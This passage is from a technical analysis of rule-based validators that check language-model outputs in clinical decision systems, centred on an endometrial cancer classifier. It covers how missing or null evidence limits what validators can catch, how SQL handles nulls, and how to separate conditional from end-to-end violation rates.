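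A consistent rule can also block a helpful reply. One check forbids numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating, and it applies even to numbers the chatbot quotes to argue against them. A reply warning that 1,200 calories a day is too low would break the rule. Both clinicians chose to keep this cautious reading.

The proofs also do not cover some parts of the system that affect its verdicts. The solver does not check the list of recognised numbers or the code that searches for them, and a language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts. The system reported a violation of the crisis check in 39 of the 81 cases where the clinicians' labels indicated none. A language model that judged the replies directly from the same rule text did so in 23. Comparison with the clinicians' labels suggests that the model extracting the facts reports signs of crisis too readily. Lyu and colleagues claim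 only that people can trace each verdict to a rule and a set of facts, not that the system's verdicts are safer.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a rule engine that their company, Aethis, is deploying for immigration cases. The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of their test scenarios, which they attribute to deterministic execution of the rules as written. They say the engine moves uncertainty from running the rules to writing them, where people can examine it, but does not remove it.

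### When a language model writes the rules

Developers increasingly use language models to turn written policies into rules, and some of these rules can never work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often this happens with policies for airline and retail customer-service agents. In their system, a language model extracts rules that allow or block an agent's actions, and a program checks the rules before use. When they turned off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work.

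One retail rule came from an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The extracted rule blocked every action until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Some airline rules depended on information that the relevant action does not take as input. Another airline rule required authentication, which the airline's system had no way to perform.

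With the checks on, none of the remaining rules had these defects. The checks only compare the names of conditions, actions and inputs, so running them doesn't require a solver or an understanding of the policy. A similar check would show that EndoGov's S3_MMRd_INT can never decide a stage IB case.

Structural checks cannot detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In a third policy, for a telecoms company, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. It passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recordings of an agent that had worked without it. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

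A hospital could do the same with past cases that specialists had reviewed, looking for rules that contradict the specialists' decisions unusually often. This would expose a reversed rule quickly, but would be much less likely to expose a missing stage limit that matters only for a few patients with POLE-mutated tumours.

Yu and colleagues also found an error shared by two separately written sets of rules. They compared the extracted airline rules with 16 handwritten ones. In the recordings, the extracted rules refused 228 times, and the handwritten rules gave the same result each time. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy booking but lets customers move to another cabin on the same flights. Both sets wrongly refused those cabin changes. This mistake emerged when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, read the full policy and judged a sample of the refusals. The transcripts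 confirmed that four of those refusals were wrong. The model was an unreliable judge overall, but it identified cases that needed checking. For EndoGov, a second program would be a good way to catch a coding error like the one behind the two p53 cases, but it might repeat a misreading of the guideline.

### Following the rules and giving good care

A decision can follow a correctly transcribed guideline and still be wrong for the patient. High-risk endometrial cancer usually calls for radiotherapy and chemotherapy, but a patient with severe heart disease may not tolerate them. EndoGov's form has no field for other illnesses.

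*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) compared rule compliance with a physician's judgement. Its checker applies 15 fixed rules to a language model's output in five stages, or "gates", which check that the output has the required format, stays within the model's permitted role, deals properly with missing information, uses the right patient's records, and remains consistent when testers alter the case. Some of these rules are quite superficial. For example, when the model recommends that a patient seek care, the checker looks for one of 14 set phrases.

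Wu and colleagues ran the checker on the output of Llama 3.1 70B for 2,935 scenarios based on patient records from three hospitals. When the outputs that the checker stopped were replaced with a message referring the user to a clinician, no rule violations reached the user. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the final outputs without knowing the checker's verdicts. The physician judged 5 of the 30 allowed outputs potentially harmful, 2 of them at the catastrophic level. The errors, which included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, did not break any of the 15 rules.

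Five out of 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3% to 33.6%. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for uncertainty in the physician's judgements. If a second physician had cleared two of the five outputs, the estimate would have dropped to 10%, and a stricter one might have found more harm among the other 25. Wu and colleagues call the review an exploratory pilot and say that measuring how far clinicians agree would require several reviewers.

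The review does not show how much harm the checker prevented either. For the 20 outputs the checker stopped, the physician saw only the replacement message, not what the model had written. The physician rated none of these messages harmful but found that all lacked critical information.

The 16.7% figure also doesn't apply to a validator like EndoGov's, which enforces a treatment guideline on a single decision, whereas most of Wu and colleagues' rules concern the form of an answer and the limits of the model's role. A checker with detailed prescribing rules might have caught the unsuitable drug, but it would have missed the neurological emergency unless someone had written a rule for it.

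## Why missing evidence limits what a validator can catch

A validator's only input is the form, so better code cannot make it catch every violation whose evidence is missing without also raising false alarms. An example with just two patients is enough to prove this.

### Two patients with the same form

Patient A has a stage IA, grade 1 endometrioid tumour of the NSMP molecular subtype. Patient B's tumour has the same stage, grade and tissue type, but it also has abnormal p53 that nobody has detected. Both forms list NSMP, stage IA and low grade, and the model proposes low risk for both patients. Under EndoGov's rules, that label is correct for A but wrong for B, whose tumour is high risk, or high-intermediate if it has not invaded the muscle wall.

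The validator receives the same form and label for A and B. Because it is deterministic, it gives both the same verdict, so it either accepts both and misses the violation in B, or flags both and raises a false alarm on A.

Pairs like this occur in practice. Dai and colleagues report that all 15 errors in their second dataset involved p53abn tumours that the validator received as NSMP.

The general statement uses the symbols defined earlier. Suppose there are two patient states w₁ and w₂ and a label y such that

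- P(w₁) = P(w₂), so both patients produce the same form;
- B(w₁, y) is false, so the label is acceptable for one patient;
- B(w₂, y) is true, so the label breaks a rule for the other.

Then no validator is both complete and free from false alarms. Completeness requires V(P(w₂), y) = flag. Since P(w₁) = P(w₂), V(P(w₁), y) = flag as well. This second flag is a false alarm because B(w₁, y) is false.

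The converse also holds. If no such pair exists, y breaks a rule either for all patients who share a form or for none of them, so a validator could flag y on exactly the forms where it breaks one. The limit therefore comes from lost information, and a form can be wrong without losing information. For example, if a laboratory always recorded p53abn as "NSMP" and NSMP as "p53abn", every form with either result would be wrong, but a programmer who knew about the swap could write a validator that reversed it.

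Randomizing the validator's decision doesn't help, because a validator that flags this form with probability q misses the violation in B with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm on A with probability q. These two error probabilities always add up to 1. A language model that judges the case from the same form and label faces the same trade-off, however capable it is. Automatic correction doesn't help either, because A and B need different labels, so any single replacement is wrong for at least one of them.

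### What each remedy changes

Every practical remedy gives up one of the premises of the proof.

| Premise | Remedy | Result for patients A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both patients produce the same form | Gather more evidence, such as a p53 stain | The forms differ, so the validator can accept A and flag B |
| The validator sees only the form | Let it read the original record | It can separate them if the record contains a p53 result |
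| The label is right for one patient and wrong for the other | Add a rule that nobody is low risk without a p53 result | The label now breaks a rule for both |
| The validator must raise no false alarms | Flag both | It catches B and flags A unnecessarily |
| The validator must miss no violations | Accept both | A passes and it misses B |
| The only verdicts are "accept" and "flag" | Add a third verdict, "cannot tell" | Someone has to investigate both |

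If nobody has yet tested for p53, only more evidence can tell the patients apart. Dai and colleagues suggest staining for p53 as a cheap check before the system accepts an NSMP result that it inferred from RNA. The stain has to be accurate, because if it looks normal in patient B, the two forms are identical again.

Reading the original record helps a validator when the evidence exists but an earlier step has lost it. *Complete escape register catalog*, a log of 31 failures and proposed fixes from a medication-review system tested on synthetic patients, describes several checks that take drug names, laboratory values and dates directly from the patient's record. These checks still have those facts when a language model's summary is faulty.

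A third verdict, "cannot tell", still depends only on the form, so A and B both receive it. It is useful because a person can then order the missing test. The verdict works like "accept" if the hospital releases these decisions without further review, and like "flag" if it blocks them indefinitely. The workload each policy creates depends on how many patients share the ambiguous form.

### How evidence goes missing

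A *null* is an explicit marker that a field has no value. It differs from a negative finding. "p53: null" means the form has no p53 result, whereas "p53: normal" reports one. Evidence can go missing at several points, and only some of these gaps are recorded as nulls.

| What happened | Example | What the validator may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the fact | The hospital does not sequence POLE | Null |
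| Nobody recorded the result | A laboratory phones it through and nobody enters it | Null |
| The extractor overlooked the record | The result is in a letter that the program did not read | Null, or "none" |
| A parser dropped part of it | A list of four problems arrives with one | A shorter list |
| A program filled in a default | An unfamiliar status becomes "normal" | An ordinary value |
| A wrong value replaced it | RNA analysis reports a p53abn tumour as NSMP | An ordinary value |

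The validator can detect the gap only when the form contains an explicit null. Five of EndoGov's 26 constructed cases had missing or null fields, so they tested this visible kind of gap. A check that all six entries are present would not catch the gap in patient B's form either, because "NSMP" fills the subtype entry.

A null also gives little indication of why a fact is missing, and the right next step depends on the reason. If nobody measured the fact, a doctor can order a test. If the extractor overlooked it, a new test would waste time and money. In one incident from the escape register, a program that summarised patient records did not recognise the category for social history and displayed "Social History: N/A". Another agent in the same system had the data, so the two were reviewing the same patient with different facts.

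Lists are harder to check than single fields because a missing item leaves no empty space. When a language model left one of ten medicines out of a care plan, the system's developers began giving it a count and a full list of the active medicines in the record. The same approach would work for a validator, which can detect the omission if a form gives a count of ten medicines but lists nine.

Defaults are a particular risk because a programmer has to choose them in advance for inputs that nobody expected. The medication-review system gave an unrecognised type of safety concern a yellow light, meaning routine review, until its developers changed the default to red. But the table that converts the reviewing agent's overall verdict into a light still defaults to green for any verdict it does not list.

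### The "otherwise" in EndoGov's subtype formula

EndoGov has a step where missing evidence could turn into an ordinary value in this way. The molecular agent's formula for direct test results checks for the three defects in turn and ends with "NSMP, otherwise".

A doctor would read NSMP to mean that tests found none of the three defects, but the formula's "otherwise" also covers a patient who is missing some test results. Dai and colleagues do not say whether all three results must be present before the program applies the formula. If one is enough, a patient with normal mismatch repair and no other result would be classified as NSMP. The program would also give that subtype a confidence of 1.0, as it does for every subtype that comes from direct results.

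Missing POLE results could cause the opposite error. If the program treats an absent result as "not mutated", it will classify a tumour with both a POLE mutation and abnormal p53 as p53abn. The validator would then enforce a high-risk classification for a patient who may need no further treatment. This could happen at any hospital that stains for p53 but does not routinely sequence POLE.

Dai and colleagues do not report either error, and their main dataset was unlikely to reveal the first. All 353 patients with one of the three defects had direct results, while 176 of the 188 NSMP patients had none. A program that wrote "NSMP" wherever the results were blank would have been right all 176 times. At a hospital where patients with p53abn tumours also lack results, the same program would hide their violations. The audit of triggers used the same "otherwise NSMP" step to assign each patient's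 reference subtype, so a missing p53 result could have produced the same mistake in both the system and the reference.

A safer formula would assign NSMP only when all three tests are negative. It would assign p53abn only when p53 is abnormal and the tests have ruled out a POLE mutation and MMRd. It would label any remaining combination of results that fits more than one subtype "unknown", which a validator can detect.

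### A parser that passed on one type of violation

The escape register describes a March 2026 incident in which a parser lost evidence that another component had found. One agent drafts a care plan and another audits it against regulatory rules. The parser converts the audit's text into a list of violations, and a router uses the list to decide whether the draft needs revision. The synthetic patient was an 86-year-old with severe kidney disease who was taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and digoxin, a heart drug.

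The auditing agent flagged violations in the draft, but the parser extracted only one type. It missed violations of regulatory tone, such as "hold digoxin" where the rules call for advice instead of an order. The router received the incomplete list and returned "proceed", so the non-compliant draft reached the pharmacist stage unrevised.

The router probably had a fault too, because the developers also changed how it classified one of the rules. But even a perfect router could not have acted on violations missing from its list, so it would have handled a draft with undetected tone violations the same way as a draft with none.

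The developers added a program that searches the draft itself for verbs that give orders, so this check no longer depends on the parser. They also added a backstop that compares the router's decision with the auditing agent's overall verdict. If the verdict is "non-compliant" but the router's decision is "proceed", the backstop sends the draft back, unless the draft has already had two revisions. This can work because the overall verdict and the list reach the backstop separately, so a contradiction between them shows that something is missing. The backstop never activated in 81 runs because the other fixes caught the violations first. The developers have therefore confirmed its logic only by analysing the code.

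The same parser could also add false evidence. In another incident, it put software messages on the list of violations, and the router treated them as clinical findings and triggered a revision. The drafting agent had nothing to correct, and its refusal overwrote an approved care plan of 91,479 characters.

### How programs handle nulls

Even when a null reaches the validator, the code may not treat it as a warning. Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* explains that in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a null means roughly "could be anything". Comparing a null with a number therefore gives unknown, a third result besides true and false. *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*, from the health data standards organisation HL7, defines a language for clinical rules (CQL) that follows the same principle.

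Rules usually combine several conditions, so the language also has to define AND, OR and NOT for unknown values. Crunchy Data's *Logical Operators*, a page of documentation for the PostgreSQL database, sets out the results. In the table below, each row combines the value on the left with the value at the top of the column:

| First condition | Second is true | Second is false | Second is unknown |
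|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown AND ... | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| True AND ... | True | False | Unknown |
| False AND ... | False | False | False |
| Unknown OR ... | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| True OR ... | True | True | True |
| False OR ... | True | False | Unknown |

NOT unknown is also unknown. In the table, a result is unknown only if it depends on the missing value. For example, EndoGov's p53 exception requires p53abn AND stage IA AND no muscle invasion. If a tumour is p53abn and its entry for muscle invasion is null, the exception is false at stage II, whatever the missing value is, but unknown at stage IA.

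SQL evaluates a condition one operator at a time, so it can return unknown even when the answer is certain. If x is null, "x < 30 OR x ≥ 30" evaluates to unknown, although it is true for every number.

The program eventually has to act, and then it must treat "unknown" as either true or false. In SQL, the choice depends on where the condition appears. A WHERE clause, which selects rows from a table, treats "unknown" as false and leaves the row out. A CHECK constraint, which restricts what people can enter in a table, treats it as true and does not reject the row.

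This can decide whether a patient receives an unsafe drug. Kidney function is commonly measured by eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Suppose a hospital forbids metformin, a diabetes drug, when eGFR is below 30. A programmer could write the rule in at least three ways:

| Form of the rule | Result if eGFR is null | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop orders WHERE eGFR < 30 | Unknown, so the query does not select it | It goes through |
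| Release orders WHERE eGFR ≥ 30 | Unknown, so the query does not select it | It stays on hold |
| CHECK (eGFR ≥ 30) | Unknown, so the constraint accepts it | It goes through |

All three versions give the same result whenever the record contains an eGFR value, so testing only complete records would not reveal any difference between them. When the eGFR is missing, the rule in the first version does not fire and gives no error, so the output for a patient with failing kidneys is the same as for a patient with healthy ones.

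A null in the rule's own data can disable the rule for every patient. Suppose a validator flags any drug that is NOT IN a list of approved drugs. If one entry in that list is null, the condition is never true, because SQL treats the null as an unknown value that could match the drug being checked.

CQL can cause a different error through its second comparison operator, "equivalent", which always returns true or false. If the subtype is null, "subtype = p53abn" is unknown, but "subtype is equivalent to p53abn" is false. Putting NOT in front of the second expression makes it true, so the program treats a missing result as a finding that the tumour is not p53abn.

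Programs without a third value often treat anything missing from the record as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. This is reasonable for an airline timetable, where a flight that is not listed does not exist, but a patient can have a disease that nobody has recorded. The medication-review system had a similar problem when searching its reference documents. It treated some passages as irrelevant because their drug-name field was empty, even when the text was about the right drug.

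*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guideline program that gives each condition one of four values: established, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. Its example is an invented patient with chest tightness, a normal first blood test for heart damage, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. The normal test doesn't contradict the signs of a possible blood clot, so the guidance on clots still applies.

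In their program, a proved trigger stays in force when it is unknown whether an exclusion (a condition that would rule the guidance out) applies. That is sensible for guidance that calls for an urgent examination. But for a rule that recommends a clot-dissolving drug unless the patient is bleeding, the same policy would recommend the drug even if nobody had checked for bleeding.

### A worked example with metformin

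An invented example using the metformin rule also illustrates the proof with numbers. A hospital has 1,000 metformin orders, 40 of them for patients whose eGFR is below 30. The eGFR is missing from the record for 10 of those 40 orders and for 150 of the other 960.

| | eGFR recorded | No eGFR recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True eGFR below 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| True eGFR 30 or above | 810 | 150 | 960 |
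| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

A *fail-open* validator lets a decision pass when a needed input is missing. Here it flags the 30 patients with a recorded low value and raises no false alarms, but it misses the 10 violations among patients without a value. A *fail-closed* validator stops the decision when the input is missing. It flags the same 30 patients and all 160 without a value, so it catches all 40 violations but raises 150 false alarms.

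If eGFR is the validator's only information about the kidneys, it can't distinguish between the 160 patients without a value, so it has to flag all of them or release all of them. With more evidence, such as age or an earlier blood test, it could flag some and release the rest. Flagging all and releasing all are both sound policies, because a null does not trigger the rule and the validator still flags every order that breaks an active rule.

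The hospital could easily overestimate the fail-open version's detection rate. The hospital's records show 30 patients with an eGFR below 30, and the validator flags all 30, so an audit based on those records would put the rate at 100%. The true rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The fail-closed version works only if the nulls reach it. Suppose a program upstream replaces every blank with a typical healthy value of 90. The validator then receives 1,000 numbers and no nulls, so it catches 30 violations and misses 10, just as the fail-open version does, even though its code has not changed.

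### What happens when different kinds of missing evidence are merged

Evidence can also be partly present, which is sometimes enough. In CQL, a date recorded only as "2012" is definitely earlier than 15 February 2014, whereas a date recorded only as "2014" may or may not be. Labelling both dates "missing" would lose that difference.

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, tested what such a merger does to recommendations. Their program takes the output of a diagnostic system for dengue, malaria and influenza and applies fixed rules to recommend tests, supportive care or urgent review. For each clinical feature, it keeps three quantities apart:

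- *Availability* is 1 if the patient's data contain any value for the feature and 0 if they do not.
- *Coverage* is the share of the feature's expected components that the data contain, from 0 to 1.
- *Activation* is how strongly the feature matches the disease, from 0 to 1.

A feature is unobserved if its availability is 0. If its availability is 1, the feature is unrepresented when coverage is 0, partial when coverage is between 0 and 1, and full when coverage is 1. Activation is separate, because a doctor may have measured a feature and found that it does not point to the disease. In data on 11,289 patients, each compared with all three diseases, Das and colleagues counted 226,880 instances of partial evidence and 111,488 of observed evidence with zero activation.

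They then took 30 patients, compared each with the three diseases, and ran the rules twice on the resulting 90 cases. The first run distinguished between unobserved, unrepresented, partial and zero-activation evidence, while the second treated all four as missing. The diagnostic scores and the rules stayed the same, but the recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 cases. The second run lost 10 recommendations for urgent review and added 30 other actions: rest and oral fluids in 10 cases each, a dengue test in 5 and an influenza test in 5.

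In all 10 cases that lost an urgent review, the patient's data contained partial evidence of haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that is a warning sign in dengue. The merged version relabelled this sign as unobserved. The rule for urgent review requires an observed warning sign with an activation of at least 0.50, so it no longer fired. Instead, a fallback rule for patients with low overall coverage recommended rest and fluids. In the 10 cases with extra tests, the program relabelled partial evidence about the test as missing and so recommended the test.

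Das and colleagues also tried a milder change, removing the label "partial" but keeping the numbers for coverage and activation. This altered all 90 written reports but none of the recommendations. To know whether such a change is safe, a developer therefore has to compare the recommendations as well as the reports.

The experiment shows that merging the states can change care, both by removing a warning and by adding tests. It doesn't show how often this would harm patients. The merger was deliberately crude, the sample was small, and nobody checked whether the 10 patients needed urgent review.

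Even with separate states, the program depends on upstream components to assign them correctly. In 12,117 of about 1.7 million rows, one field marked a feature as observed while another marked it as missing, because two parts of the software used different definitions. The program relies on the "observed" field. Das and colleagues acknowledge that if this field is wrong about a test result, the program may fail to recommend a test the patient needs.

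Language models have particular difficulty distinguishing "no" from "not documented". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two sizes of GPT-5.4 read hospital discharge summaries and fill in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts for the same information. Across 6,500 summaries, the answers to the prompts disagreed 24,523 times. In 68.6% of the disagreements, one answer was "no" and the other "not documented". Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% between "yes" and "no".

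When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", median agreement between prompts (kappa) rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger one. But merging them would also remove the null that a fail-closed validator needs. Murin had no human reference labels, so the study measures how often the answers differ, not which are right. The disagreement still matters for a validator, because for the same summary one prompt may yield "no", which releases an order, while another yields "not documented", which puts the order on hold.

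## Measuring failures before and after the rule layer

A wrong label can reach a patient because the rule layer failed to enforce a rule, or because the rule's trigger was missing from the form. A single error rate combines the two, so developers can't use it to decide whether to work on the rules or on the extraction. Dai and colleagues therefore report two rates for EndoGov.

The *conditional violation rate* describes the rule layer and is the share of violations among patients whose trigger reached the form. To describe the whole system, we use the *end-to-end violation rate*, which is the share among all patients who have a trigger, whether or not it reached the form.

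### How the two rates fit together

Three probabilities connect the rates, all for a patient who truly has a trigger:

- s, the trigger sensitivity, is the chance that the trigger reaches the form.
- c, the conditional violation rate, is the chance of a label that breaks the rule when the trigger has reached the form.
- q is the chance of a label that breaks the rule when the trigger has not reached the form.

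The trigger reaches the form and the label is still wrong with probability sc. The trigger goes missing and the label is wrong with probability (1 − s)q. No patient can be in both groups, so the probabilities add up:

end-to-end rate = (1 − s)q + sc

A validator that corrects every violation it can detect reduces c to zero, but it cannot reduce the remaining (1 − s)q.

q is usually below 1 because a patient can get the right label for another reason. EndoGov puts a stage III p53abn tumour in the high-risk group because of its stage, even if the form wrongly lists it as NSMP. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues removed the program that calculates the stage from MedDEx, a lung cancer system, the share of patients with exactly the right stage fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points.

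The formula leaves out patients without a trigger, so overtreatment caused by a false p53abn result raises neither rate. Developers have to count false triggers separately.

### EndoGov's audit of 212 patients

Dai and colleagues audited 212 patients in their main dataset whose tumours had a POLE mutation or abnormal p53. The trigger reached the form in 201 of them, and all 201 got the label that the rule requires. Of the 11 patients whose trigger went missing, 6 still got the right label from the steps that handle cases without an override, and 5 got a wrong one. So

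- s = 201/212 = 94.8%
- c = 0/201 = 0.0%
- q = 5/11 = 45.5%

and the end-to-end rate is (11/212) × (5/11) + 0 = 5/212, or 2.4%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 5.4%.

A system with the same validator would be much less safe at a hospital where more triggers go missing. The table holds c at zero and varies only s. One column uses the audit's value of q, and the other assumes that every missed trigger leads to a wrong label.

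| Trigger sensitivity (s) | End-to-end rate if q = 45.5% | End-to-end rate if q = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% (the audit) | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 50% |

The second column is a rough guide at best, because its value of q comes from 11 patients and has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 72%. The column also depends on the mix of patients, since a missed p53abn result matters less at stage III than at stage I.

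An average sensitivity can also hide a group in which the extraction nearly always fails. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), which tests a similar division of work outside medicine, gives an example from airline baggage and fare rules. A small language model entered "U.S." as the region of a flight from Wuhan to Portland, so the program that applies the rules charged domestic fees. The model made the same mistake for flights involving Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. In a tax case, the rule program again worked correctly, but the model had misread one digit of a business's receipts, and that $200 error changed the final amount by $1,956.

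### Direct tests and RNA inference

EndoGov put 98.6% of the 365 patients with direct test results in the right risk group, but only 85.2% of the 176 patients whose subtype it had to infer from RNA. Dai and colleagues treat this 13.4-point gap as evidence that RNA inference is the system's main weakness.

The comparison is less clear than it looks because everyone in the RNA group had an NSMP tumour. These patients are the hardest to classify because their risk depends on several findings together, whereas one rule is enough to classify most POLEmut and p53abn cases.

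Wrong subtypes can also explain at most one of the 26 wrong labels in the RNA group. Dai and colleagues count 12 NSMP patients whose subtype the RNA analysis got wrong, and 11 of them still received the right label. Elsewhere, however, they attribute all 26 wrong labels to confusion between p53abn and NSMP.

Misread grades may have caused some of the other errors. The pathology agent's closest match was right for 82% of patients, and it mostly confused grade 2 with grade 3. Under EndoGov's rules, that mistake moves an NSMP patient at stage IA from low to intermediate risk. This change in risk group is the most common error among the patients without an override (9 of 22). A misread grade is also an upstream error, but a p53 stain would not fix it.

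The RNA group contains only NSMP patients, so the main dataset cannot show how often RNA inference misses a true trigger. The only hint comes from Dai and colleagues, who mention that matching on RNA alone found the right subtype in 9.1% of cases, worse than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four subtypes. A hospital without direct tests should not assume that the audit's sensitivity of 94.8% applies to it.

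### The external cohort

The second dataset gives stronger evidence that most errors arise before the rule layer. It has 95 patients from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), an American research programme. EndoGov labelled 80 of them correctly. An override rule decided 17 cases, all correctly. The 15 errors were all p53abn tumours listed as NSMP, and they occurred in the 78 cases that no override rule decided.

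LabMedica's *Proteogenomic Characterization of Endometrial Carcinoma Analyzed* (2020), a news report on the original study of these tumours, reports 20 tumours in the "copy-number-high" group, the research category that corresponds to p53abn. If EndoGov's reference labels match this grouping, 15 of the 20 p53abn patients (75%) got a wrong label.

The published results don't show whether the trigger reached the form for the other five. If it did for all five, s = 25% and q = 100%. If it did for none, s = 0% and q = 75%. The end-to-end rate is 75% in both cases, so it doesn't establish that the conditional rate is above zero.

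The 17 correct override cases are weak evidence about the p53 rule in particular. At most five could have been p53abn patients whose trigger reached the form. *EMMA-STRAT* (Patel, Salumets and Modhukur, 2026) describes what appears to be the same cohort and lists 17 patients at stage III or IV. EndoGov has an override for those stages regardless of subtype, so most or all of the 17 cases may have resulted from the stage rules.

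A correct override shows only that the program follows the guideline tables, because the reference labels come from the same tables as the rules. The 15 errors are more informative because the reference subtypes came from laboratory analysis of the tumours, not from the guideline.

Fourteen of the 15 patients were high-risk and got a lower label, which under the guideline would mean too little treatment. The other patient's reference label must have been intermediate risk, since EndoGov made no errors on low-risk or high-intermediate patients. This patient probably had a stage IA tumour without muscle invasion, which EndoGov's p53 exception places in a higher risk group than the restated 2021 table does. Making the p53 result available would probably have corrected the 14 high-risk labels but changed this patient's label to another incorrect one.

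A better detector could raise s without any change to the validator. Patel and colleagues trained a model to infer the four subtypes from RNA, microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) and DNA methylation (chemical marks that affect which genes are active). On the 95-patient cohort, it identified, on average, 86.2% of the tumours in each subtype (95% confidence interval 76.3% to 93.7%). If it did about that well on p53abn tumours, it would miss about 14% of them, and with c at zero the end-to-end rate could not exceed that. However, few hospitals have all three kinds of data, and Patel and colleagues describe the model as a research tool.

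### The patients left out of the audit

The audit's conditional rate of 0.0% depends on which patients were counted. Dai and colleagues started with 224 patients and excluded 12 whose triggers were borderline. Both known rule violations, the two p53abn patients who wrongly got the stage IA exception, were among those 12.

Putting the 12 back changes the result. If all 12 triggers reached the form and the other 10 patients got the right label, as the paper's report of only two violations suggests, then s = 213/224, c = 2/213 and q = 5/11. The end-to-end rate is then 5/224 + 2/224 = 7/224, or 3.1%.

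The paper's end-to-end formula would not give this figure, because it counts only wrong labels that follow a missed trigger. It contains (1 − s)q but not sc. The omission makes no difference in the audit, where c is zero. With all 224 patients, though, the formula gives 5/224, or 2.2%, so adding two violations to the data would make the system look slightly safer than the published 2.4%.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have the same problem with unclear results. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* notes that they often analyse only complete cases, although STARD, the reporting standard for such studies, recommends assessing the effect of missing data or estimating the missing values. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that excluding ambiguous results can leave only the clear-cut cases at either extreme. It recommends reporting ambiguous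 results separately and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy.

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* evaluates an AI system that sometimes returned no diagnosis. It reports how often the system answered, how well its answers agreed with a human's, and its accuracy across all 59 patients with every non-answer counted as wrong. Counting all 12 of EndoGov's borderline patients as failures in the same way gives a failure rate of 17/224, or 7.6%. This is a worst case, because EndoGov did label these patients and the uncertainty was about their triggers. For uncertainty in the reference itself, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a three-by-three table in which the test and the reference can each be positive, negative or inconclusive. Such a table would have shown the 12 patients and their two violations.

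### Counts that do not agree

Dai and colleagues report a conditional rate of 0.93% for the 224 patients, but two violations in 224 is 0.89%. They may have divided by 215, the number of cases decided by the POLE rule (49) and the general p53 rule (166), which would give 0.93%.

This affects the comparison with ordinary neural networks, which broke overriding rules in 6.4% to 7.8% of cases. A network has no separate step at which a trigger can be missed, so its rate includes every kind of failure, whereas a conditional rate for EndoGov leaves out the patients whose triggers it missed. EndoGov's end-to-end rate of about 3% is therefore a fairer comparison. It is still lower than the networks' rates, but by a factor of about two instead of seven.

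Several other counts in the paper conflict:

| Quantity | One count | Another count |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a POLEmut or p53abn tumour | 212 in the audit | 206 in the whole dataset (48 and 158) |
| Missed triggers | 11 | None |
| False triggers | 8 | 12, of which 9 were POLEmut or p53abn |
| Patients among the 224 whose trigger reached the form | All 224 | At most 213, if the 212 audited patients are a subset |
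| Patients given the wrong subtype | 32 of 529 | 12 of 541 |

Different sources of reference labels could explain some of these conflicts. One set of labels has 162 p53abn tumours among 530 patients, while another has 158 among all 541. The false-trigger count also doesn't fit the reported specificity, the share of patients without a trigger that the system correctly identified. A specificity of 96.1% with 8 false triggers implies about 205 patients without a trigger, but the dataset has more than 300.

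The conflict over missed triggers matters most for safety. If EndoGov missed none, s is 100% and the end-to-end rate equals the conditional rate, 2/206 or 1.0%. If it missed 11, the rate is 3.1% with the borderline patients included. The repairs needed also depend on which count is right. With no missed triggers, the only violations left would be the two from the faulty exception, which a programmer could fix. A list of each patient's true subtype, subtype on the form, required label and final label would resolve the conflict.

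## What to do when a missing input could change the verdict

A validator that stops every decision with a missing input will often do so for nothing, because many missing inputs could not change the verdict whatever their value. It can recognise these cases by trying every possible value. Let C(X) be the set of complete forms that agree with form X wherever X has an entry and contain some possible value wherever X has a gap. For a proposed label y, a violation is

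- *certain* if y breaks the rules on every form in C(X);
- *possible* if y breaks the rules on some of those forms but not all;
- *excluded* if y breaks the rules on none of them.

The validator can flag a label that definitely violates a rule, or accept one when a violation has been ruled out, without waiting for the missing input. It needs more evidence only when a violation is possible but not certain.

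Take a hospital that stains tumours for p53 and mismatch repair but does not sequence POLE. Under EndoGov's rules, the importance of the missing result depends on the other findings:

| Known findings | Label if POLE is normal | Label if POLE is mutated | Proposed label | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stains, stage IA, endometrioid grade 1 | Low | Low | Low | Excluded |
| Normal stains, stage IB, endometrioid grade 1 | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate | Possible |
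| Normal stains, stage IB, endometrioid grade 1 | Intermediate | Low | High | Certain |
| Abnormal p53, normal mismatch repair, stage II | High | Low | High | Possible |

Sequencing could not change the first patient's label, so she does not need it for this purpose. In the third row, the validator can flag "high" as wrong even though it cannot determine which of the other two labels is right.

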